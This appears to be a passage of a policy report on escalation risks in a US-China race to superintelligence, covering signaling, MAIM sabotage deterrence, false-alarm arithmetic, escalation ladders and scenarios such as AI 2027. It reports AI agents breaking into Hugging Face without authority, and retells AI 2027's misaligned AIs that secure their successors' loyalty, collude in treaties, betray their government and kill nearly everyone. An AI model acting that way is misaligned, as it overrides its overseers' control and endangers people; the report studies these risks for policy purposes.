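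Companies make these signals harder to read. Mueller advises a leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military power to an insecure rival, but he notes that the American government has a small voice on the subject compared with companies and individuals who promote AGI to attract investment. When an American executive predicts superintelligence within two years, an analyst in Beijing has to judge whether the executive believes it or is trying to attract investors.

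### How a bluff can trap its maker

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the speaker the same whether or not it is true. Suppose a lagging government would gain 0.5 if the leader paused its AI project. If warning of an attack costs nothing, a bluffing government will issue the same warning as a sincere one, and the leader learns nothing from it. A costly signal distinguishes them. Suppose preparing forces for an attack costs a sincere government 0.2, because it would need most of the preparations anyway, but costs a bluffer 0.6. Only the sincere government would prepare its forces to gain 0.5, so the leader can infer that a government making these preparations is sincere.

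Leaders can also stake their reputations by making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. This makes a threat more believable but also more dangerous. Suppose a government would lose 0.3 by attacking and nothing by staying quiet, so it does not want to fight. It still announces that it will destroy its rival's project unless work stops, and it would now lose 0.4 at home and among its allies by backing down. If the rival keeps working, the government attacks, because it would lose more by backing down. The rival was right that the government did not want a war, but it might have given way if it had known how much the government would lose by retreating.

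Between nuclear powers, the largest threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would be suicidal. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear bargaining, described a way around this, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can take steps that might lead to a nuclear war, without threatening to start one deliberately, and let its rival decide whether to keep running the risk.

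Suppose a country rates nuclear war as a loss of 100 and losing the AI race as a loss of 5. Its government would not choose war, but it might accept up to a 5% chance of war to avoid losing the race. A rival that rates losing the race as a loss of only 3 should give way once the risk passes 3%. But neither government knows the other's limit, so each may take another step to find out, and five steps that each carry a 1% chance of war add up to nearly 5%. A government can also underestimate the risk of a step. In October 1962, American ships blockading Cuba dropped practice depth charges to force Soviet submarines to the surface, without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

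Sabotage could work as this kind of threat. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate before all-out war. Causing damage is more convincing than making a speech because the attacker has to give something up and risk retaliation.

The target's threats are also hard to make credible. Mueller argues that retaliation in kind may not deter a country that is losing the race, because it would give up its own weaker AI program to destroy a stronger one, as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and its rival might doubt that it would follow through. The most extreme way to remove that doubt is to automate the response so that no person can cancel it, but then a false alarm would also trigger it.

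### When defense looks like preparation

Governments can frighten each other without making threats. In the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed in 1978, one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, and their response makes the first state less safe.

Suppose an American company, worried about theft, moves its largest project to a guarded site and stops publishing its results. Chinese analysts notice that a project they used to follow has disappeared. A secret American bid for superintelligence would look the same to them, so they advise their government to prepare sabotage. American intelligence detects the preparations, and the company adds more protection.

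Jervis argued that this spiral is worst when attackers have the advantage and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive preparations are hard to tell apart in AI. Kreps observes that nuclear rivals could count missiles, whereas progress in AI lies in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders can't easily assess. Private companies also do much of the most advanced work, so a company's competitive misstep could alarm a foreign government even if the company's own government had no hostile plan.

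Mueller is less worried about protection itself, because most measures that protect an AI industry, unlike tanks or bombers, provide little offensive power, and many ways of making the industry more resilient threaten nobody. This argument is convincing for backup power supplies or spare capacity, but less so for heavy security around a single project, because the rival fears what the project might produce.

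The two governments already describe the same policies differently. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If MAIM's supporters are right, a growing American lead would frighten China into sabotage. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed November's new American limits on renting advanced chips.

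Kreps worries about a long run-up to AGI and concludes that fast, visible progress would be safer. She blames uncertainty for much of the danger of the early nuclear age, with its crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba, and thinks AGI might help leaders forecast how a rival would interpret a move. She concedes that governments could compound the same mistakes by trusting such forecasts too much. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, objects that speed leads developers to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on progress being visible, and countries in a race have reason to hide theirs.

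### What an alarm is worth

Arnold objects that MAIM requires each country to know when the other is close to superintelligence, and that neither can know this reliably. Chips and data centers are easiest to watch, but a better algorithm could matter more. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having built it for much less than American companies spent on theirs. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to respond.

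The work is also spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States that develop frontier models. Arnold thinks China can monitor its rival more easily, because American companies have poor security, while Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate even though they publish many of their models. Spying to monitor a project also looks much like spying to steal from it, so efforts to reduce the uncertainty could themselves cause a confrontation.

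A country can therefore overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. In Arnold's example, American analysts see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake it for a surge toward superintelligence, which leads to sabotage and then retaliation. Analysts could also miss a powerful new design and do nothing. Each country knows that the other could make these mistakes. A government that expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence has a reason to attack first, whether or not it is close.

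A warning that a rival is close to superintelligence may be more likely to be false than true, even if the warning system catches most real cases. Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a rival is close, and their system catches 80% of real cases but gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. In 1,000 such situations, the rival would be close in 50, and the system would catch 40 of them. It would also raise 95 false alarms in the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be real, so an alarm would mean about a 30% chance that the rival is close. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true rates.

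| Situation | Chance before the alarm | Real cases caught | False-alarm rate | Chance after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Rival hides its progress | 5% | 40% | 10% | 17% |
| Leaders are already suspicious | 30% | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| Better monitoring reduces false alarms | 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% |

In the previous section's examples, an attack expected to bring heavy losses made sense only if the rival was more than 80% likely to gain a decisive advantage, and one expected to bring light losses made sense if it was more than 40% likely. In the basic example, a single alarm justifies neither attack, especially as a rival that is close might still fail. After a second alarm, there is a 77% chance that the rival is close, but only if the two alarms are independent. If two agencies rely on the same informant, their alarms count as one. Repeated assessments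 also make a false alarm more likely. If analysts make ten independent assessments of a rival that is never close, there is a 65% chance that they will raise at least one false alarm.

The suspicious leaders in the table have the same evidence as the calm ones but end up more than twice as confident. This is one way a long rivalry, or a few alarming speeches, could turn an ambiguous report into a reason to attack.

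Hendrycks and Khoja repeat that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, and add that MAIM at least includes inspections and other ways to learn what rivals are doing. But a policy of sabotaging dangerous projects makes each misidentification more harmful.

Delaney expects China to have time to notice an intelligence explosion, because AI progress has been steady and a sudden jump would be surprising. But he thinks China could still miss the danger, because many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. They might watch American progress closely and still misjudge where it was going.

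### Red lines and small steps

Governments might guess less if they agreed on what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would set the threshold at an intelligence recursion, when AI does its own research with no human help. Delaney replies that even this would happen gradually. AI might do half of a company's research one year and nine-tenths the next, with no single day when the company crossed the threshold.

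A country could exploit this with salami tactics, taking what it wants in steps too small to fight over. If a 10% increase in computing power is never worth a war, a leading country that adds 10% a month will have more than tripled its computing power after a year. Its rival would have to attack over another 10% increase or accept all the growth so far.

Vague red lines can still deter. Delaney points out that Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but would probably be bolder if it were sure that no NATO country ever would. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, American generals have suggested they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival seems eager to find out where the limit is. They admit that a red line can be too vague, and reject "AGI" as one because nobody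 agrees on what it means.

Mueller notes that an exact red line makes a threat more credible but shows an opponent how far it can safely go. Leaders also dislike limiting their own choices, and both American and Russian leaders have failed to carry out specific threats in the past decade.

The examples of successful ambiguity are less reassuring than they look, because ambiguity works best when both sides at least agree on which kinds of action are dangerous. A pilot who crosses a border knows that the other side will see it as a provocation, but a company that trains a larger model may think it is doing business as usual and not realize that there is a line to avoid.

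### Anonymous sabotage and accidental attacks

Sabotage is tempting partly because the attacker can deny it. Hendrycks and Khoja say the risk of sabotage can deter a country whether or not anyone could identify the attacker. They also say a country could use early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it had crossed a line. That is difficult to do anonymously, because the victim may not know who attacked it or may think its equipment failed. If the attacker makes its responsibility clear, it gives up the protection of secrecy and puts both governments' reputations at stake.

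Identifying the attacker is less of a problem after a large attack. Mueller thinks no country could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, and that attacks subtle enough to hide may also do less damage. He has reservations about most defensive measures but none about better ways of identifying attackers, which would help deter real attacks and protect countries that are wrongly blamed.

AI agents might carry out an attack that no government ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without authority. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on the incident, along with one by the evaluation group METR, as evidence that AI systems can knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. They do not suggest that a government might mistake such an incident for an attack by another state, but it plausibly could. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese laboratory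 during a crisis, the intrusion would come from American computers and might look skilled and deliberate. Washington would deny responsibility whether or not it had ordered the attack.

Time pressure would make this worse. OpenAI and METR published their reports on August 26, weeks after the break-in, but leaders in a crisis might have only hours to decide what to do. An ordinary accident, such as a fire at a data center, could raise the same suspicion if it happened when tensions were high.

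An accident might not start a war by itself. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not begin by accident, because leaders still have to decide to fight. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could trigger or escalate a war. An accident is more likely to matter by adding to the fears of leaders who already expect an attack.

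### Two bluffs and their consequences

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped to look strong while pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin. American intelligence agencies could not check the claim, and some of their forecasts put the Soviet arsenal at hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap" and expanded American missile programs soon after taking office.

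The Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles ready to fire. American intelligence learned this from satellite photographs in 1961, and that October a senior Pentagon official publicly described the American lead. Khrushchev had provoked a buildup that he could not match, and his weakness was now public. The next year he secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Many historians think he did so partly to repair the imbalance, though he also wanted to protect Cuba. The bluff therefore contributed to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. A bluff about AI could be harder to expose, because satellite photographs can't show how good a secret algorithm is.

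Saddam Hussein's bluff was seen by both Iran and the United States. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed chemical and biological weapons that it had hidden from United Nations inspectors. It did not let the inspectors watch, it did not keep records that would satisfy them, and it obstructed their work for years. After his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator that he had feared showing Iran how weak Iraq was. The American government took the same evasions as a sign that he still had weapons. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles. The United States still invaded in March 2003, and it found none either.

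Historians disagree about how much this ambiguity mattered, since some American officials wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons. But by the time he cooperated more fully, few people in Washington believed him. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments can nearly always find words or actions that confirm their suspicions. AI companies also have the problem of speaking to two audiences, since a claim that superintelligence is near may please investors and alarm a rival country's intelligence service.

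These two cases show that weak countries sometimes invite the response they fear by pretending to be strong. Readers can't infer from them how often bluffs fail, since historians know about these bluffs partly because they were exposed, and a government that bluffed successfully would have good reason to keep quiet.

### Verification, hotlines and the US-China channel

Verification addresses the cause of the problem by letting each government check what the other says. In the table, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% raised the chance that an alarm was correct from 30% to 68%. Fewer innocent projects would come under suspicion, but a government would also have better grounds to attack when an alarm sounded. Verification is therefore safest if the two countries have agreed beforehand on what happens after a violation, such as a halt and a joint inspection.

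Kreps suggests tracking computing power and electricity use, which would reveal large projects without exposing a company's code. Hendrycks and Khoja add checks on where chips are, and describe early research on verification as promising. These methods would detect huge data centers more easily than they would detect the algorithmic breakthroughs that worry Arnold. Arnold also objects that the AI-assisted inspections MAIM's supporters hope for do not exist yet.

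Countries may refuse to be open in any case. Kreps acknowledges that a government could fall behind if it reveals its progress while its rival hides, and that China might prefer secrecy. Openness also conflicts with security, because gaps in protection that let rivals monitor AI companies would also help thieves. Delaney notes that people who favor MAIM over an American race might want AI companies to stop short of the strongest protection against hackers, so that rivals could still see what they were doing.

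Hotlines are easier to set up because they don't require inspections. Washington and Moscow established one in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A hotline helps when both governments want to avoid a war and need to correct a mistake quickly. It can't make a denial believable, and it doesn't help if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defense minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

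The United States and China took a step of this kind in 2026. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade talks in September, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News reported. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

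On November 10, Bessent said the channel would let each country alert the other directly to serious incidents, and that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a meeting of the dialogue or any use of the channel.

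Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. If both governments kept to this, neither could fully automate retaliation, and someone would be able to question a false alarm.

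So far, though, the understanding is mostly cheap talk. VOA notes that no written statement after the meeting mentioned it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major. Nothing in the understanding restricts covert sabotage, which is how a conflict over superintelligence would most likely begin.

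The incident channel could be more useful, especially if an AI agent acted without authority. Washington could warn Beijing within hours that a company had lost control of its agents, instead of leaving Chinese investigators to work out where an attack came from. To be believable, the warning would have to include information Washington would rather not reveal, such as the company's name and records that Chinese experts could check. Both governments could build trust by reporting small, embarrassing incidents before a crisis, when lying would gain them little. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives them an early chance to agree on what to report through the channel.

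## Written scenarios: from sabotage to open war

Theory can explain when a single attack might look worthwhile, and written scenarios trace how each side might then respond to the other. The best known is *On Escalation* (1965) by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, which sets out a ladder of 44 steps from a diplomatic quarrel to all-out nuclear war. Analysts of an AI race describe a shorter ladder that runs from espionage through cyberattacks, deniable physical sabotage and the killing of researchers to conventional strikes and limited nuclear use.

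### The order of hostile acts

Espionage comes first because both countries already do it. A government spies more when it can no longer see a rival's progress or wants to copy it. The victim usually limits its response to expulsions, prosecutions and better security, because it spies too. In 2015, after hackers stole the records of more than 20 million Americans from the government's personnel office, the head of US intelligence, James Clapper, called China the leading suspect. He added that his own agencies would have done the same given the chance. AI makes spying more provocative, because an intruder who can read a laboratory's files may also be able to damage them. A company that finds a spy in its systems during a crisis may assume that sabotage will follow.

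A government could launch a cyberattack after a warning that a rival's AI has begun to do most of its own research. The paper that proposed MAIM distinguishes covert attacks, which make a model perform worse than its makers expected, from overt ones, which visibly disrupt a data center or its power supply. The victim would probably respond with its own cyberattack, and it might hit other civilian systems if the attacker had no AI project worth disrupting. The escalation could easily stop here, since engineers can repair most of the damage and governments have rarely answered a cyberattack with bombs. But the attacker also has a reason to go further if the damage can be repaired. A project that loses three weeks and then disconnects its computers from outside networks is still close to finishing, and hackers can no longer reach it.

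Saboteurs on site might still be able to start a fire or damage equipment in a way that looks like an accident. The targeted country might respond with similar acts, arrest suspected agents or put its forces on alert. It might also decide to accept the cover story. When explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea in September 2022, nobody could prove at first who was responsible, and no government retaliated with force. A fire that killed workers would be harder to overlook, even if the saboteurs had not meant to kill anyone.

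Killing researchers is a larger step because the deaths are intended and irreversible. The MAIM paper leaves it out of its escalation ladder, but Israel has killed Iranian nuclear scientists. A government might try it if it believed a few people held knowledge their project could not replace. That is doubtful in AI, where thousands of people at several companies share the knowledge and much of it is written down in code. Killing people would achieve even less once AI was doing most of the research. It could also bring reprisals against the attacker's scientists, and a public that had ignored months of cyberattacks would probably demand them. Beijing would have another reason to hesitate, since many researchers at American laboratories come from China.

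Conventional strikes on data centers or power plants would be open acts of war. A leader might order them if everything else had failed and superintelligence seemed weeks away. Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, which The Intercept (2026) calls the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history, but Iran was already at war. The response to a first strike would depend partly on geography. The United States has bombers and bases within reach of China, but China has few conventional weapons that can reach the American mainland. Beijing might instead hit American bases in Japan or Guam, which would kill soldiers and could bring Japan into the war. The best chance to stop the fighting would come right after the first strike, if the attacker announced it had finished and the victim believed it.

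Limited nuclear use means firing one or a few weapons, at a military target or as a demonstration, hoping the other side will back down. A government might consider it if it were losing a conventional war or thought it was about to lose its nuclear forces. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but the United States has made no such promise. The country attacked might agree to a cease-fire or fire back. Nobody knows which is more likely, because no country has used a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed enemy.

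Governments do not have to take these steps in order. A government that thinks it has six weeks left to act cannot spend four of them finding out whether a cyberattack worked. A small attack also gives the victim a reason to prepare for larger ones. A frightened government may therefore want to start with a large attack, even though both sides would find it easiest to stop escalating after a small one.

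### The MAIM paper's outcome tree

The MAIM paper contains a diagram of what could follow if the United States launched a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. If China sabotages the project, the result is escalation. If it doesn't, one of the two countries pulls ahead and starts an intelligence recursion. If that country loses control of the recursion, everyone dies, an outcome the paper calls "omnicide". If it keeps control and builds a superweapon, it crushes its rival.

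The last possibility, in which the leading country keeps control but gets no superweapon, also ends in escalation. In the paper's example, the American project outpaces China but never produces superintelligence. The balance of power hardly changes, but Beijing condemns the attempt itself as a severe escalation, so even a failed project could provoke a crisis.

The diagram gives no probabilities, so calling extreme escalation the typical outcome is a judgment. Some invented numbers show what it depends on. Suppose there is a 60% chance that China sabotages the project. If China does not, the leader has a 50% chance of losing control and, if it keeps control, a 50% chance of building a superweapon. The chance of escalation is then 70%, of extinction 20%, and of one country crushing the other 10%. If the chance of sabotage falls to 20%, escalation falls to 40%, but extinction rises to 40% and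 conquest to 20%.

The tree summarizes the case for MAIM. Sabotage looks attractive because the alternatives it shows are so bad, and someone who thought loss of control unlikely would see much less benefit in sabotage. The tree also treats escalation as an endpoint, though escalation could mean anything from a trade embargo to a nuclear war. It has no branch in which sabotage works and the victim quietly gives up, or in which the two countries reach an agreement after the project begins. The paper discusses such an agreement elsewhere, as a hoped-for outcome.

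### Theft, retaliation and a bargain in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, fills in much of what the tree leaves out. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. China has gathered much of its computing power at one guarded site. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, an AI that can roughly triple the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has disconnected its most important computers from outside networks. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

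By August, officials in both capitals understand that an intelligence explosion has begun. The Americans consider physical strikes on Chinese data centers. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and its hawks want to blockade or invade Taiwan, the source of most American AI chips. China's leaders tell their generals to keep both options ready but do not yet think the danger justifies war. Diplomats on both sides begin to consider an arms control treaty.

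In October a whistleblower reveals evidence that OpenBrain's newest AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. The story then splits into two versions. In one, the United States presses on because it fears losing its lead. The AI designs its successor to be loyal to it, both countries build up robot armies, and the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty. The two AIs together design a new AI to enforce the treaty, and both governments agree to this. The new AI serves neither government, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

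In the other version, OpenBrain shuts down the suspect AI and builds a safer one, using computing power that the American government took from other companies. China does not slow down, and its own AI becomes misaligned. The American and Chinese AIs again negotiate a treaty, and the Chinese AI betrays its government for a share of the resources of outer space. An AI again enforces the treaty, but this AI favors the American side, and the Chinese government later falls.

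The two countries avoid war in both versions because an AI built into both sides' machines solves Fearon's commitment problem by enforcing promises that neither government could make credibly by itself. Rendall and colleagues mention a similar possibility. The arrangement saves many lives in one version but leads to the death of nearly everyone in the other, and the governments that sign the treaty can't tell which version they are in.

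The story also complicates the hope that theft might replace attack. Stealing Agent-2 weakens China's reason to destroy OpenBrain's model, but it also gives Washington a reason to attack China. Whether the theft makes war more or less likely depends on how angrily Washington responds, and the authors chose to have that response fail.

### If China gets there first

*AI 2027* and the MAIM paper's tree both begin with an American lead or an American project. *Superpowers and AGI* also considers a Chinese lead. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which published it on August 27, 2026. Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and examines four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is close to having it, one has it, and both have it. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring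 dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence, which might sometimes prove unworkable.

Newspapers and websites mostly reported the study as a call to consider bombing Chinese data centers. Its published recommendations are milder. One is that the American government hold an exercise on when and how it might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. Another is that it be ready to copy or steal the technology if China succeeds first. Others include diplomatic channels with China on AI and better ways to track progress. Neither the recommendations nor the rest of the summary mentions a military strike.

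The lines about bombing seem to come from the body of the report, where attacks are among the options for a country that has fallen behind. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that such a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the report calls kinetic attacks the "final option" and the one with "the most escalation risk".

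Stokes also said at an online event on September 3 that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to the work of an earlier generation of officials, who learned about nuclear weapons and then worked backwards from the science to the policy. Some articles did not distinguish these spoken remarks from his written ones.

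Stokes lists bombing as a last resort and recommends that the government study intervention, but he does not recommend an attack. That difference matters less to a foreign government than it might seem, because militaries study options to have them ready. Wilkins takes "laggard state" to mean the United States, but if an American company reached AGI first, China would be the laggard, and the same list of options would describe what it might do.

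Global Times, a nationalist newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, responded with an editorial that called the report "highly inflammatory" and said talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". The editorial noted that Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated Asia policy at the White House, helped found CNAS in 2007, and it warned that extreme ideas could pass from think tanks into government. It also quoted Stokes's remark about working backwards and wrongly presented it as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start.

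The editorial argued more convincingly that if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids can be labeled a "strategic threat", no country's digital infrastructure is safe. MAIM's supporters hope to solve this problem with inspections. The editorial did not say how China would respond to a strike, only that both countries are nuclear powers and that the meaning of such a strike "needs no elaboration". A reader in Washington could take this as a nuclear warning or as ordinary newspaper rhetoric, and the wording may have been deliberately vague.

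CNAS says policymakers will have to manage a constant tension between rivalry and coordination. Its own advice contains that tension, because an exercise on how to stop China's AGI program would make talks about AGI harder if Beijing learned of it. The editorial shows that Chinese commentators already treat a think tank's discussion of the subject as evidence of what Washington might do.

### The route through Taiwan

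A war could also start over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI and spread to data centers later. A declaration of independence, an election result or a collision between warships could begin the crisis. A 2005 Chinese law authorizes "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if Beijing decides that peaceful unification has become impossible.

China might start with a blockade because it could tighten or lift one as the crisis developed. It could begin by having its coast guard stop and inspect ships, and call this law enforcement. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so its chip factories could lose power before anyone fired a shot. The United States, which has never said clearly whether it would defend Taiwan, would have to decide whether to escort ships through. An escort gives both navies a chance to back down, but it puts armed ships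 close together with orders that may conflict.

An invasion would give both governments less time to decide. If American forces intervened, they would probably attack the invasion fleet and might then attack ports and missile launchers on the Chinese mainland. China might attack American bases in the region, perhaps before the United States had decided to fight. By then, both governments would have accepted most of the consequences that had deterred them from bombing each other's AI projects.

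In an example from the section on preventive attack, a government that expected to lose 0.3 by attacking needed to think its rival was more than 80% likely to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose that government is already fighting a war over Taiwan, and also attacking data centers would add only 0.05 to its expected loss. If nothing else changes in the inequality, the threshold drops to 30%. Attacking the data centers would still add some loss, because striking deep inside a nuclear power's territory is more dangerous than sinking its ships. But leaders who would never have started a war over AI might attack an AI project during a war over Taiwan.

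In a war over an island, a commander might bomb a commercial data center without thinking about superintelligence at all, because armed forces use these centers for communications, intelligence and planning. If the building also held the attacked country's largest AI training project, that country's government could conclude that the enemy was using the war to win the race to superintelligence. It might then deliberately retaliate against the enemy's AI facilities, extending the war to AI.

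Fear about AI could also cause the war over Taiwan, as the hawks in *AI 2027* want. A blockade would stop the flow of new chips but wouldn't affect those already in American data centers, so it would be a poor way to stop recursive self-improvement that was only a few months off. It would make more sense a year or more earlier, when both governments would be less sure that superintelligence was coming. China would also lose whatever it gets from Taiwan's factories, and since it has fewer chips to begin with, the shortage might hurt it just as much.

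Even if Beijing planned the blockade only to put pressure on Taiwan's government, American officials who believed the race would be over within two years might see it as an attack on the AI supply chain. They would then demand more than a return to normal shipping, and Beijing might not understand why.

### How the scenarios end

None of the AI scenarios above continues to nuclear use, but the novel *2034* (2021), by Elliot Ackerman and the retired American admiral James Stavridis, does. The war starts in the South China Sea, where China disables the communications of American warships and sinks them. The conflict grows until the United States destroys the Chinese port of Zhanjiang with a nuclear weapon. China responds by destroying San Diego and Galveston, and an American aircraft then destroys Shanghai while India intervenes to stop the war. Each government considers its nuclear strike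 limited, but tens of millions of people in the four cities are left dead or at risk.

| Scenario | Trigger | First hostile act | First lethal act | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM tree, with sabotage | American project for superintelligence | Chinese sabotage | Not stated | Escalation of unstated size |
| MAIM tree, control lost | American project for superintelligence | None needed | Killing by the AI | Human extinction |
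| *AI 2027*, race continues | American lead in AI research | Chinese theft of a model | The AI's biological attack | Treaty, then loss of control |
| *AI 2027*, race slows | American lead in AI research | Chinese theft of a model | None between the two countries | Treaty on American terms |
| CNAS, China ahead | China has AGI or is close to it | Theft, sabotage or cyberattack | Possible strikes on data centers | Left open |
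| Taiwan route | Political crisis over Taiwan | Blockade or invasion | Fighting around Taiwan | Cease-fire, limited war or nuclear war |
| *2034* | Naval clash | Cyberattack on warships | Sinking of warships | Nuclear exchange, then Indian intervention |

Most analysts want the race to end in negotiated restraint, but in the scenarios governments reach it only with help from AI. They might reach it without that help if a frightening but limited incident showed both sides what was coming. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, sorts possible futures by how centralized AGI development is, and includes one in which development halts. Either a treaty or a war that wrecked the chip factories could cause such a halt, so a halt alone would not prove that governments had negotiated restraint.

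One side might instead yield. The leading country might stop its project under threat, or the lagging one might decide that living under a stronger rival is better than fighting it. Leaders find this easier if they can hide part of the bargain. Khrushchev publicly withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962, while Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. A president who closed an AI project would also want a visible concession in return, such as inspections in China. A settlement imposed by a superintelligence, as in the second version of *AI 2027*, is closer to surrender, even if it is formally negotiated.

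Sabotage might also continue for years without either side winning or escalating. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute include this among the four scenarios in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), though they prefer an internationally agreed halt. Continued sabotage would suit governments that wanted to avoid both war and a treaty, but any attack could go badly wrong. If each attack had a 2% chance of doing so, and there were five a year, the chance of at least one going badly wrong within ten years would be 64%.

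A limited war would end without either country using nuclear weapons, perhaps after they had struck each other's data centers and bases. It might settle very little, because researchers would survive and companies could rebuild. The country that had lost more of its compute would be further behind than before, and it would still have reason to fear its rival, along with new grievances from the war. Unless the cease-fire included some way to monitor AI projects, the two governments could again face the decision of whether to attack within a few years.

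Nuclear war and loss of control of AI are usually the endings people most want to avoid, but a scenario can include both, or combine either with another ending. A government at war might hand more decisions to AI systems and test them less, which would make loss of control more likely. Loss of control could also happen in peacetime, under a treaty that both governments welcomed. A count of endings is therefore misleading if it records only the state of relations between the two countries at the end of each scenario.

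### What a coherent story proves

A scenario can show that an outcome is possible if its assumptions hold. It also has to specify who decides what and when, details that general arguments about racing often omit. A reader who rejects *AI 2027*, for instance, has to say which step would go differently.

A written scenario can't show that its outcome is likely, and its detail makes this easy to forget. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations completely, for any reason. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a complete break would follow. The second group gave higher estimates, although a break after an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion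 made the story easier to believe by giving the break a cause.

A six-step scenario in which each step has a 70% chance of following from the one before has only a 12% chance of coming true. War could still be much more likely than any single scenario, because there may be many routes to it. Ten mutually exclusive routes with a 1% chance each would add up to a 10% chance of war. Showing that one scenario is far-fetched is therefore only weak evidence that war is unlikely.

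Authors also decide how their characters behave. China's leaders don't move against Taiwan in *AI 2027* because Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote them that way, and the same facts would support a version in which the hawks won the argument. Burdette and Demelash's three scenarios instead vary the conditions to see when the pressure to attack rises.

Some of the people who would make these decisions have read these scenarios. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, in which the theft of a model leads to American cyberattacks and then to military movements around Taiwan. A leader who remembers this may be quicker to see a real theft as the start of a similar escalation.

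## Historical and recent cases: attacks on rivals' strategic programs

Leaders have had to decide whether to attack a rival's nuclear program, which is the closest precedent for an AI project that a rival fears. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and describes many others that governments planned and then dropped. The table lists the cases most relevant to a contest between the United States and China.

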